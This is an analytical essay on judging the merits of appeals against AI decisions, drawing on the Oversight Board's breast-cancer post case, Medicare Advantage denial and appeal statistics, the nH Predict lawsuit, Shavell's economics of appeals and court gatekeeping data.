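# Judging the Merits of Appeals Against AI Decisions, and the Technical Knowledge It Takes

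## What is an appeal against an AI decision, and who has to judge its merits?

An appeal against an AI decision is a request to review a decision about a person that an AI system made, or that a human made largely by following the system's output. Insurers use such systems when they end payment for care, lenders when they refuse credit, employers when they screen applicants, and social media companies when they take down posts. The person affected may object that the decision was wrong on the facts or the rules, or that the system behind it was unsound. The *merits* of the appeal concern whether these objections are right, which is separate from procedural questions such as whether the person filed the right form on time.

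A case from Brazil shows the stages. In October 2020, a user posted a picture to Instagram for "Pink October", a breast cancer campaign. Five of the picture's eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered nipples. A classifier that Facebook (now Meta) had trained to find nudity in photos detected and removed the post. Facebook told the user that the post broke Instagram's guidelines. The company's more detailed rules expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness, but the classifier had failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the image.

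The user appealed unsuccessfully to Facebook, then to the Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that issues binding rulings on the company's content decisions. Facebook noticed its mistake only after the Board had chosen to hear the case and assigned it to a panel. It restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended, and argued that nothing remained to decide. The panel overturned the removal anyway, as the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* recounts.

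Three parties had to judge whether the removal was right. The user, as *appellant*, had to decide whether an appeal was worth filing. The Board, as *gatekeeper*, had to select this appeal from all the others. The panel, as *reviewer*, had to uphold or overturn the removal. Each could tell from the picture and the rule that this removal was wrong, without knowing how the classifier worked. Facebook asked the Board to consider the outcome and not the method, but the panel declined and recommended that the company improve its detection of text inside images. Similar removals continued. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more awareness posts that the company removed under the same nudity policy.

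### Mandatory and discretionary review

The Oversight Board may decline to hear an appeal, which lawyers call *discretionary review*, and it declines nearly all of them. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) reports 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or about one decision per 8,600 appeals, though a single decision can cover several posts. Of the 65, 31 were "summary" decisions, which the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines as cases where Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the post. In those cases, the Board's selection of the post was enough to bring the mistake to light.

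Under *mandatory review*, anyone who files a proper appeal gets a ruling. American patients with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older people, have access to this kind of review. STAT's *Denied by AI* (2023) followed one such patient, Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3. Her doctor had ordered her to keep off the leg for at least six weeks. An algorithm her insurer used predicted a 15-day stay, and the insurer stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted end date. Millam still could not put weight on the leg, and staff were moving her with a hoist.

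Medicare's rules provide for five stages of appeal. Millam and her daughter lost the first, before the insurer itself, and the second, before an outside medical reviewer. Then they went to a federal judge, who ruled in November that the insurer must pay in full. By then Millam had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000. Nobody had selected her case for review at any of these stages.

People often use the *overturn rate*, the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer reverses the original decision, to measure how many decisions were wrong. The rate can mislead even if we set aside who appeals and who doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media platforms out of court, under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them (72%), the platform never sent the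 content, so the Centre found for the user by default, without anyone judging the merits. When reviewers saw the content, they overturned the platform's decision in 59% of cases. Counting every win for the user would give an overturn rate of 88%, mostly because the platforms so seldom sent the content.

### The proposal to bring humans in only on appeal

Most plans for human oversight of AI put a person "in the loop" to check each output before it takes effect. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) proposed a cheaper alternative, in which the AI system decides alone and a human expert comes in only when somebody appeals. Their examples are mainly medical, such as allocating kidneys and choosing an embryo in fertility treatment, but they intend the idea to apply to lending, hiring and other fields.

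They give six reasons for having humans review decisions on appeal rather than at the first stage. Experts are expensive and scarce, so their time is best spent on contested cases. Appellants know things about their own situation that the system's designers left out, and their appeals can show which data to add. Having a say also makes people trust the process more. A woman with few eggs left may badly want the option of taking an algorithm's embryo ranking to an embryologist, while a younger patient might accept the ranking. Involving a human at the first stage can make decisions worse, since human judges are less consistent than algorithms and have their own biases. Moral questions get more careful attention on appeal. Finally, a reviewer can correct errors and catch exceptional cases, such as a kidney patient in Hawaii who faces an unusually long wait for an organ because of the distance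 from the mainland.

Two of these reasons are in tension. The proposal saves money only if few people appeal, but it corrects errors only if those few include the people who received wrong decisions, because a wrong decision stands if nobody appeals it. Cohen and colleagues argue by analogy with courts and use no data. They report "little direct empirical evidence" comparing different ways of involving humans, and present their argument as a prompt for that research.

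Cohen and colleagues borrow three features from the courts. One is the *standard of review*, the degree to which a reviewer defers to the first decision. An American appeal court decides some questions "de novo", as if nobody had ruled on them before. On others it corrects only "clear error", usually because the trial judge watched the witnesses and was better placed to decide. Cohen and colleagues would divide questions between humans and AI on the same principle. Whether to flag a spot on an X-ray is purely a question of accuracy, and the AI may be more accurate, so they would have the reviewer correct only clear error. They would have a human decide de novo whether a model is unfair or badly specified.

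Their example of the latter is a hospital algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had cost less to treat, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them than for other patients with the same level of need. Cohen and colleagues suggest that human reviewers may spot this sort of error more easily, but add that it is "not that easily detected". They later observe that the problem may be invisible in any one case and visible only across many. That seems right, because a low cost figure in a single patient's file doesn't show that the algorithm is biased.

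In some appeals systems, nobody has defined what would count as winning, and reviewers may decide as they like. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists this among the ways a right to challenge an algorithm can fail.

The second borrowed feature is centralisation. One specialised team would hear every appeal against the same AI system, much as a single American court hears patent appeals, and it could group similar cases. The third is how easy or hard it should be to appeal, or in their phrase "glide paths or obstacle courses". If a human reviews everything, the savings of automation disappear, so the designers might let the appeal panel refuse cases, charge a fee, or penalise frivolous appeals. If they worry instead that only wealthy or sophisticated people will appeal, they might provide free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, or pay a reward to appellants who win.

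### Who is "deciding whether to take an appeal"?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether "those deciding whether to take an appeal" can know the merits of the case, or whether they have the technical literacy to understand the specific AI. Cohen and colleagues do not say who these people are.

In American legal usage, the person who takes an appeal is the one who lost. The paper uses the phrase this way when it explains that the losing party "can take an appeal" to a Circuit Court, and again when it proposes a flat fee "to take an appeal". The remark therefore most naturally refers to the appellant. But it could also refer to the panel that chooses which appeals to hear, because the paper describes the Supreme Court as determining "what cases to take", and the passage that ends with the remark proposes giving appeal panels that same power.

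The two readings lead to different designs. If appellants can tell roughly how strong their cases are, a fee will deter those with weak ones. Otherwise, the fee favours the wealthy and stubborn, and free help makes more sense. Giving gatekeepers discretion saves effort and does little harm if they can recognise a wrong decision from a short filing. If they can't, they will turn away good appeals unheard, and nobody will find out. The two readings need to be examined separately, because evidence that patients know when an insurer has wronged them doesn't show whether a panel can sort a hundred thousand files.

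Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a "triggering standard", enough information to start a review, from an "overturn standard", enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard for their own account, so the person affected has to show a serious possibility of error, and the reviewer then determines whether there was one. On that view, Cohen and colleagues ask for more than they need when they speak of knowing the merits. A well-founded suspicion would be enough for filing, and probably for selection as well, and only the reviewer would have to be right about the merits.

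There is also an objection to having gatekeepers at all. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the company whose decision is in dispute should not control whether an appeal body may hear the case, and that reviewers must have access to the record. The objection to company control largely doesn't apply to the Oversight Board, which chooses its own cases. It does apply to the design Cohen and colleagues mostly have in mind, in which appeals are part of an organisation's own risk management. A panel with the power to refuse cases would then belong to the same hospital or insurer that made the decision.

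### Four ways for a decision to be wrong

What it means to know the merits of an appeal depends on what has gone wrong. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government AI systems, lists several sources of error. It takes its definition of "wrong" from American administrative law, where the term covers decisions that are arbitrary, unlawful or without substantial evidence. For judging appeals, it helps to sort the possible errors into four kinds.

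A decision may rest on a *false input*, such as a debt that the applicant has already paid off. It may rest on accurate data but ignore a *missed circumstance*, a decisive fact that the system never received, as with the kidney patient in Hawaii. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has just broken a leg. The data may also be accurate and complete but the *model unsound*, because its developers trained it on biased data or had it predict the wrong thing, as with the hospital costs. Finally, a decision may involve *unlawful use*, where the law forbids deciding in this way however good the prediction is. A rejected applicant whom the model would have accepted had they been white has a complaint of this kind. So may patients whose insurers rely on predicted recovery times instead of Medicare's own criteria.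 A lawsuit against UnitedHealth over one such algorithm, nH Predict, began in November 2023 and was still running in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give definitions that make the first three senses precise. For a loan, let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. A factually correct decision approves the applicant exactly when y = 1, but no lender can observe y in advance. The lender can at best look at the applicant's features x (income, debts and so on), work out the probability p(x) of repayment, and approve if it exceeds a chosen threshold τ. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision that follows this rule "epistemically correct". In practice the lender has only recorded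 features and a model's estimate of the probability. An input is false if the recorded features differ from the true ones, a model is unsound if its estimate differs from the true probability, and a circumstance is missed if it lies outside x altogether.

They also count *predictive multiplicity* as a ground for reversal. This occurs when the evidence supports several models equally but the models give the same person different results, so the refusal depends on which model the lender happened to pick.

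Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability of at least 0.8, and a hundred applicants each have a true probability of 0.75. The lender refuses all hundred, and 75 of them would have repaid. Those 75 refusals are wrong in fact, even though the data are accurate, the model is perfect and the lender followed its own rule. Unless an applicant has new evidence, no appellant, gatekeeper or reviewer can tell which 75 would have repaid, however much they know about the system, so an appeal can only challenge the threshold.

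A refusal can be wrong in more than one sense. The classifier missed a circumstance in the Brazilian user's case, the words on the picture, and anyone looking at many such posts would see that it handled text in images badly.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Three kinds of knowledge might reveal an error, and different people tend to hold them. Millam's daughter had *knowledge of the case*. She knew that her mother could not stand up or get to the bathroom alone. *Domain expertise* is knowledge of the field, which here means knowing which patients need skilled nursing and what Medicare covers. *Model-specific literacy* is knowledge of the particular AI system, including its inputs, thresholds and version, what it predicts, and how often it errs and for whom.

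General technical training does not supply that last kind of knowledge. STAT describes how nH Predict takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, finds similar people in a database of six million, and returns an expected length of stay. A good statistician could read that description and still not know how often the prediction fails for a patient who lives alone and has memory problems. When STAT reported on the tool in 2023, NaviHealth, the company behind it, had published no study of the tool's real-world performance. The company said it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions and routinely shared the findings with doctors and patients. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents such patients in Wisconsin, said her clients never receive the algorithm's report and she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint.

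Huang and Grote think it unreasonable to expect ordinary people to assess a model's reliability, since that takes statistical and computational skill. They would have experts check the model and assure everyone else that it meets proper standards. That leaves the appellant to argue from the facts of the case, which were enough in Millam's appeal. The outside medical reviewer, which presumably had the most domain expertise, found that she had no medical need for daily skilled nursing, but the judge called her "a safety risk" and ruled in her favor.

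## Do the people affected know when an AI decision is wrong?

Millam's daughter was right about her mother's case. An appeals system that waits for people to complain needs many appellants who, like her, are right. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Shavell (1995) argued that a legal system can have reason to spend money on appeals rather than on better trials, because the losing party often has information about whether the decision was wrong. Better trials cost more in every case, whereas an appeal costs something only when somebody files one. If the people who file are mostly those with wrong decisions against them, the appeals body finds errors cheaply. The same reasoning supports Cohen and colleagues' proposal to bring in humans only on appeal.

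### How the cost of appealing can separate strong cases from weak ones

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a $10,000 treatment. A reviewer has an 80% chance of reversing the refusal if it was wrong and, because reviewers make mistakes, a 20% chance if it was right. An appeal is then worth $8,000 on average to a wrongly refused patient (0.8 × $10,000) and $2,000 to a rightly refused one (0.2 × $10,000). If appealing costs between $2,000 and $8,000 in fees, time and trouble, and patients know whether the refusal was wrong, only the wrongly refused will appeal.

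In a footnote to his *Reply to a Comment* (1996), Shavell gave the general condition under which only people with wrong decisions appeal. The cost of an appeal must be lower than the expected return from appealing a wrong decision and higher than the expected return from appealing a correct one. If appeals are so cheap that everyone files, the state can add a fee to bring the total cost between the two returns. If they are so expensive that nobody files, it can pay a subsidy. The model therefore supports both the fees and the free help that Cohen and colleagues suggest, depending on what an appeal costs people now.

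A single fee won't suit everyone, though. For a $1,000 treatment, the two returns are $800 and $200, so a $5,000 fee would deter every patient.

The range of workable costs also depends on the reviewer. In the example, the range is $6,000 wide because the reviewer is 60 percentage points more likely to reverse a wrong refusal than a right one. A reviewer who went along with the AI system, or one who granted every appeal, would be equally likely to reverse right and wrong refusals, so no fee could separate the wrongly refused patients from the rightly refused ones.

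The bigger difficulty is that people may not know whether the decision was wrong. Suppose some patients think it 60% likely that their refusal was wrong, and the others think it 40% likely. An appeal is worth 0.6 × $8,000 + 0.4 × $2,000 = $5,600 to the more confident patients and 0.4 × $8,000 + 0.6 × $2,000 = $4,400 to the others. Only a cost between $4,400 and $5,600 would now deter the second group but not the first, a range of $1,200 instead of $6,000. Whoever sets the fee would have to keep the total cost within that range while guessing how much each patient's time and worry add to it.

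Even a perfectly chosen fee would then separate confident patients from doubtful ones, which is less useful than separating wrong refusals from right ones. If the patients' estimates are accurate, 40% of those who appeal were correctly refused, and 40% of those who don't appeal were wrongly refused. Those who appeal would win 56% of the time, and the others would have won 44% of the time, so the reviewer would hear cases only slightly stronger than the ones nobody brought.

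Another economist, Edward Schwartz, questioned Shavell's assumption that judges ignore the fact that somebody appealed. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, a judge could reverse every decision without reading the case, and once people noticed this, everyone would appeal. Shavell replied that the law teachers he had consulted thought it unseemly, and perhaps a reversible error, for a judge to cite the filing of an appeal as a reason for the ruling. That convention restrains courts, but an insurer reviewing its own denials isn't bound by it and may have its own reasons to grant almost every appeal.

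Appellants in American courts don't seem especially good at picking winning cases. According to Shavell (2009), *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, about three quarters of the hundreds of thousands of appeals filed in the United States each year fail, even though appellants usually have lawyers to estimate their chances. They may still be judging their chances correctly, since a one-in-four chance can be worth taking when a lot of money is at stake. Shavell also points out that appellants don't pay the other side's costs or the court's, which encourages them to appeal too often.

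### What patients do in Medicare Advantage

The appeal figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run insurance in Millam's case, are very different from the courts'. Its insurers require doctors to ask for approval before giving many kinds of care, which is called *prior authorisation*. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024 in full or in part, or 7.7% of them. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials and won at least partly in 80.7% of the appeals. Roughly 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

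The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, examined requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities after a hospital stay. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that the insurers denied 12% of requests, with individual insurers' rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

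The contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

A companion study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers more intensive care in inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which treat people recovering from conditions such as strokes or brain injuries, and in long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions at once. Appeals over this care succeeded much less often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds the denial and appeal rates from the same investigation. The last column below shows the share of all denials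 reversed on appeal, which is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility (June 2024) | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation (June 2024) | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital (June 2024) | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| All services (2024) | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

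The nursing-facility figures don't show whether patients know when a denial is wrong. Shavell's model would predict these figures if patients always knew. The 18% whose denials were wrong would appeal and nearly always win, and the other 82% would not appeal because they knew the insurer was right. But the figures would look the same if most denials were wrong and most patients didn't realise it, or realised it and were too ill to appeal.

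Some evidence suggests that people appeal selectively. KFF puts the average payment for a stay under traditional, government-run Medicare in 2023 at $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital. Across these three types of care, the appeal rate rises with the price and the success rate falls. Shavell's model implies this pattern, since a larger stake makes a weaker case worth bringing. The pattern is similar for the few services that require prior authorisation under traditional Medicare. In 2022, people appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%.

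This pattern deserves only limited weight because the kinds of care differ in their medical criteria as well as in price. An $8,000 price difference is unlikely to explain why the success rate drops from 95% for nursing facilities to 43% for rehabilitation. Hospital outpatient services in traditional Medicare also do not fit the pattern, with an appeal rate of 6.6% and a success rate of only 22.2%.

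The trend in Medicare Advantage appeals suggests that many good cases go unfiled. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and appellants won more than 80% of appeals every year. If the additional appellants had won only half the time, the overall success rate would have dropped to around 70%. Their cases were apparently almost as strong as the rest, so strong cases probably remain among the denials that nobody appealed. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the denials themselves may have changed over those five years.

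The statistics also don't measure patients' knowledge separately, because they combine appeals by patients with those by their doctors and hospitals. A doctor has medical expertise and has probably seen the same insurer deny the same treatment before. Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, had by far the lowest appeal rate of the large insurers in 2024, at 1.6%. CVS had the highest, at 19.9%. Kaiser's doctors may be better at requesting only what the insurer will cover, or less willing to challenge it. The few appeals against Kaiser weren't unusually strong, since 51% succeeded, the lowest success rate of any large insurer.

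### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

HHS OIG concludes that insurers initially denied "some enrollees" care they needed, and that the high overturn rate raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed. This wording is careful, because a reader who sees that insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials may easily conclude that 95% of denials were wrong.

If every appeal ruling was correct, 17 of every 100 nursing-facility denials were wrong, one was right, and 82 are unknown because nobody appealed them. The true error rate could be anywhere from 17%, if all 82 were correct, to 99%, if all 82 were wrong. The same calculation for rehabilitation gives 13% to 82%. Narrowing these ranges would require reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials.

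We also can't assume that the rulings on appeal were correct. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents the insurer required. If the doctor sends them with the appeal and the insurer then approves the care, the insurer may still have been right to deny the first request, even though the patient needed the treatment all along. The patient experienced a wrong decision that delayed treatment by days, but someone judging the quality of the insurer's reviewers or software would count it as a paperwork problem.

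Insurers may also concede appeals they could have won. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent review entity, an outside body that decides again. If that body disagrees with the insurer, the plan's "star rating", Medicare's public quality score, suffers. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may therefore prefer to reverse a denial rather than let the case go further. Even an insurer that reversed every appealed nursing-facility denial would keep 82 out of every 100 denials in force, and would never have to defend one before the outside body.

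In Shavell's model, the state sets up the appeals system to reduce the total cost of errors and of correcting them. An insurer that runs its own appeals has a different incentive, because it saves money on every wrong denial that isn't overturned.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to outside review, so the gap gives some idea of how much automatic escalation matters. HHS OIG has suggested that it may encourage insurers to look harder at their denials on the first appeal. That would be a better reason for reversing denials than protecting a star rating,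 but either would raise the overturn rate.

The difference also appears within a single company. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 54% in its marketplace plans and no more than 48% in Medicaid. UnitedHealth is an awkward exception, because it reversed 81% in Medicaid, where nothing forces a case onward. Older patients may also simply have stronger claims. (The 67% for 2025 does not mean that appellants have done worse since 2024. It covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, while the 80.7% covers all requests at all insurers.)

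Overturn rates for the same kind of care also vary too widely for patients' knowledge to explain the differences. For inpatient rehabilitation, they ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, and one company's customers are probably not six times better at recognising a wrong denial. Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that people appealed. When an insurer reverses nearly every appealed denial, like the reviewer in the earlier example who grants every appeal, we can learn very little from a successful appeal about whether the denial was wrong.

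None of these statistics separates AI decisions from human ones. Insurers report how many requests they denied, but not whether software recommended the denial or a nurse decided on it unaided. The 97% for naviHealth is poor evidence about nH Predict, the AI tool the company developed, because the figure concerns admission to nursing facilities and nH Predict estimates how long patients will need to stay.

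### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth are the estates of patients whose coverage for care after a hospital stay was terminated, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota writes in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) that they allege UnitedHealth and naviHealth "used an artificial intelligence program called nH Predict to deny medical care coverage", in breach of the patients' insurance agreements.

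The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appealed such denials won more than 90% of the time, as Zachary (2026) recounts in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. Even if this is true, the figure is an overturn rate, with all the problems just described, so it would not show that the algorithm is wrong 90% of the time.

UnitedHealth denies liability. In its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), it notes that the court has already dismissed most of the claims. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

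The remaining claims are essentially a contract dispute. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say they paid premiums for a promised claims review process, that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for it, and that they would not have paid as much had they known. A complaint of unlawful use like this one depends on what happened inside the company, so a patient could have grounds for one without suspecting it. Millam's daughter knew her mother's condition but could not see who or what had reviewed the claim.

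Finding this out takes a long time, even with lawyers. In March 2026, more than two years into the suit, the court was still ordering UnitedHealth to hand over documents. Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the court granted the plaintiffs' requests, in whole or in part, in six of seven categories. An ordinary appellant often has only days to act and cannot wait that long.

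By September 2026 the court had not decided whether the case may proceed as a class action or whether the remaining allegations are true. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth on September 1 to amend its answer. The company wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar customers from claiming damages over prices a company has filed with a regulator. The judge also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming their experts to October 14 and told both sides to propose new dates for the later steps. The tracker lists another scheduling order on September 18.

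### What people need in order to recognise a wrong decision

Appeal statistics show who filed and who won, but little about what the people affected understood. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people with varying knowledge of AI who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. The interviewers described a system that the city of Amsterdam had designed but not deployed. When somebody reports an address, the system estimates the probability that the owner is renting it out illegally. Each participant imagined that the system had flagged their own home, and explained what they would contest, how they would argue it and what information they would want.

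The participants wanted information to help them understand the decision and put things right, but they didn't expect information alone to be enough. They wanted to discuss the decision with the officials who operated the system and with outsiders such as legal advisers. They also wanted support from the city and from other people the system had flagged, and to know who was responsible for what. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision is cooperative work. This fits poorly with a model in which each appellant privately estimates the odds of success and decides whether to pay.

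Their review of earlier research distinguishes recourse from appeal. *Recourse* means changing the inputs to get a different result, for example by paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. An *appeal* claims that the decision was faulty. Much of the work on explaining AI decisions to the people affected has aimed at recourse. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan knows what to do next, but still doesn't know whether the refusal was wrong. People may also object to the data sources, the purpose of the system or the use of automation at all, and an explanation of a single output gives them little information about these.

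The study is limited evidence about who can recognise a mistake. The situation was imaginary, and the interviewers asked people what they would want but didn't test whether it helped them tell a right decision from a wrong one. Someone who asks for the system's error rate might not know how to use it.

Even understanding the decision letter can be hard. In earlier KFF research, a quarter of insured adults reported difficulty understanding specific terms their health insurer used. These people may be less likely to appeal, but the Medicare Advantage data can't confirm it. Insurers report totals for each of their contracts with the government, so the data don't show whether people who don't appeal a denial are older, sicker, poorer or less educated than those who do.

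Illness and delay probably keep some patients from appealing. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed treatment by five to six days on average for the three kinds of care that HHS OIG studied. Many patients owe a daily charge while they wait in hospital. A patient in that position may go home even when she is certain that the insurer is wrong. In Shavell's terms, appealing costs her more than even a strong case is worth to her. A fee for appealing would make this worse. Explaining the algorithm to her wouldn't help, but having someone file the appeal for her might.

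How much people know also depends on the kind of decision. An Amsterdam homeowner accused of renting out a flat illegally knows whether the accusation is true. A patient knows how ill she feels but may not know what Medicare covers, though her doctor can often tell her. A loan applicant refused because the lender predicts a default has much less to go on, since the prediction is about the future. A fee for appealing would therefore suit the homeowners better than the loan applicants.

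## Can those who select appeals pick out the wrong decisions?

An appeal may have to pass a screening before anyone decides it. Cohen and colleagues would let appeal panels refuse cases to save effort, which works only if choosing a case takes much less time than deciding it. Screeners therefore work from little evidence, usually a short written request, a copy of the decision and perhaps a reply from the other side. A judge of Canada's Federal Court who screens a challenge to a refugee decision does not have the file of the tribunal that refused the claim, and depends on the applicant's lawyer to reconstruct it. A screener with similar papers on an AI decision would see the refusal and the appellant's objections, but not the data the system had used or how often it makes mistakes.

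Gatekeepers also differ in what they look for. The Canadian judges are supposed to look for possible mistakes, and to allow a hearing for anyone with a "fairly arguable case". The US Supreme Court looks mainly for important legal questions, preferably ones on which lower courts disagree. Under its rules, it rarely hears a case just because a court got the facts wrong. Under its charter, the Oversight Board is likewise supposed to favour cases that could guide Meta's future decisions. Millam's appeal depended on whether one woman could stand on a broken leg. A gatekeeper looking for mistakes might well have picked it, but one looking for important questions would almost certainly have turned it down.

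Most of the evidence on how well gatekeepers choose comes from courts, where the original decisions were human ones.

### High reversal rates at the US Supreme Court

In the term that began in October 2024, the Supreme Court considered 4,021 petitions and agreed to hear 68, or 1.7%, according to the Harvard Law Review's annual count, *The Statistics* (2025). It reversed or set aside the lower court's ruling in 44 (75%) of the 59 cases that came by petition and received full opinions that term. That was fairly typical, since Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)* gives an average of 71.4% since 2007. The Texas Supreme Court, which also hears mostly petitions for review, reversed 75.8% of its argued cases in 2025–2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*. The federal courts of appeals, which mostly cannot choose their cases, reversed only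 7.9% in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts figures.

The same nine justices choose the cases and decide them, so their reversals don't show that they can find the wrong rulings in a pile of mostly right ones. Four votes are enough to take a case and five to reverse, so a justice who dislikes a ruling has good reason to vote to hear it. If the justices then reverse, that shows only that they still disagree with the ruling. Testing how well they select cases would require someone else to decide those cases.

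The preference for disputed questions also raises the reversal rate. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) covers a year of conflicts between the regional appeals courts. When two of these courts answer the same question in opposite ways, at least one of them must be wrong. A gatekeeper who picked one case from each conflict by tossing a coin would have a reversal rate of about 50% without knowing which court was wrong.

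A reversal may not reveal a mistake. A commentator on SCOTUSblog argues that a reversal by the Supreme Court doesn't mean the lower court was wrong, because the Supreme Court just "gets the last word". On this account, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, was often reversed because it was to the left of the justices. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, is now reversed because it goes further right than they want to go. An insurer's appeal panel could likewise have a high overturn rate because it disagrees with the claims department about policy.

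Finally, nobody reviewed the rulings challenged in the roughly 3,900 petitions that failed, so the reversal rate would be the same whether ten of those rulings were wrong or two thousand were.

The justices sometimes think a petition shows an error so plainly that they reverse without full written arguments or a hearing. Vladeck, in *Bonus 232*, counted eight of these "summary reversals" partway through the 2025 term, after two in the previous term and none in the one before. Gatekeepers can therefore be confident of a mistake from the petition alone, but this is very rare among thousands of petitions, and again nobody else checks whether the justices were right.

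Petitioners who paid the Court's fee got a hearing in 64 of 1,369 cases (4.7%), while those too poor to pay got one in 4 of 2,652 (0.2%). The poorer petitioners may have had weaker cases, but they also often write their petitions without a lawyer. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026) reports that applications without a lawyer almost never succeed at the Supreme Court of Canada. A gatekeeper who reads only the petition will have trouble telling a weak case from a badly presented one.

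### Permission to challenge refugee decisions in Canada

People refused asylum by Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but they first need the court's permission, known as *leave*. A single judge decides whether to grant it, based only on written documents. The test is meant to be easy to pass. In a 1991 case, the court explained that leave should not be granted lightly, but an applicant with any apparent possibility of success should get the benefit of the doubt. If leave is refused, the applicant can be deported without any judge having considered the case in full.

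In *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations*, Rehaag (2012) examined more than 23,000 applications from 2005 to 2010. Judges granted leave in about 16% of the contested refugee cases, but one judge granted it in 1.36% and another in 77.97%. More than a third of the judges had grant rates over 50% above or below the average. Rehaag concluded that the result depended largely on which judge got the file.

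Mactavish (2015), one of the court's judges, acknowledged that some colleagues granted leave more often than others and wrote that the court was trying to develop a more consistent approach. Rehaag (2019) repeated the study in *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations (II)*, with over 33,000 cases from 2008 to 2016. The average rate of granting leave had risen to 22.2% and the range among judges had narrowed, but it still ran from 5.3% to 49.2%. Rehaag told York University (*Osgoode prof finds refugee determinations in Canada woefully subjective*) that from 2013 to 2016, a claimant who was lucky with the leave judge was more than ten times as likely to succeed as an unlucky one.

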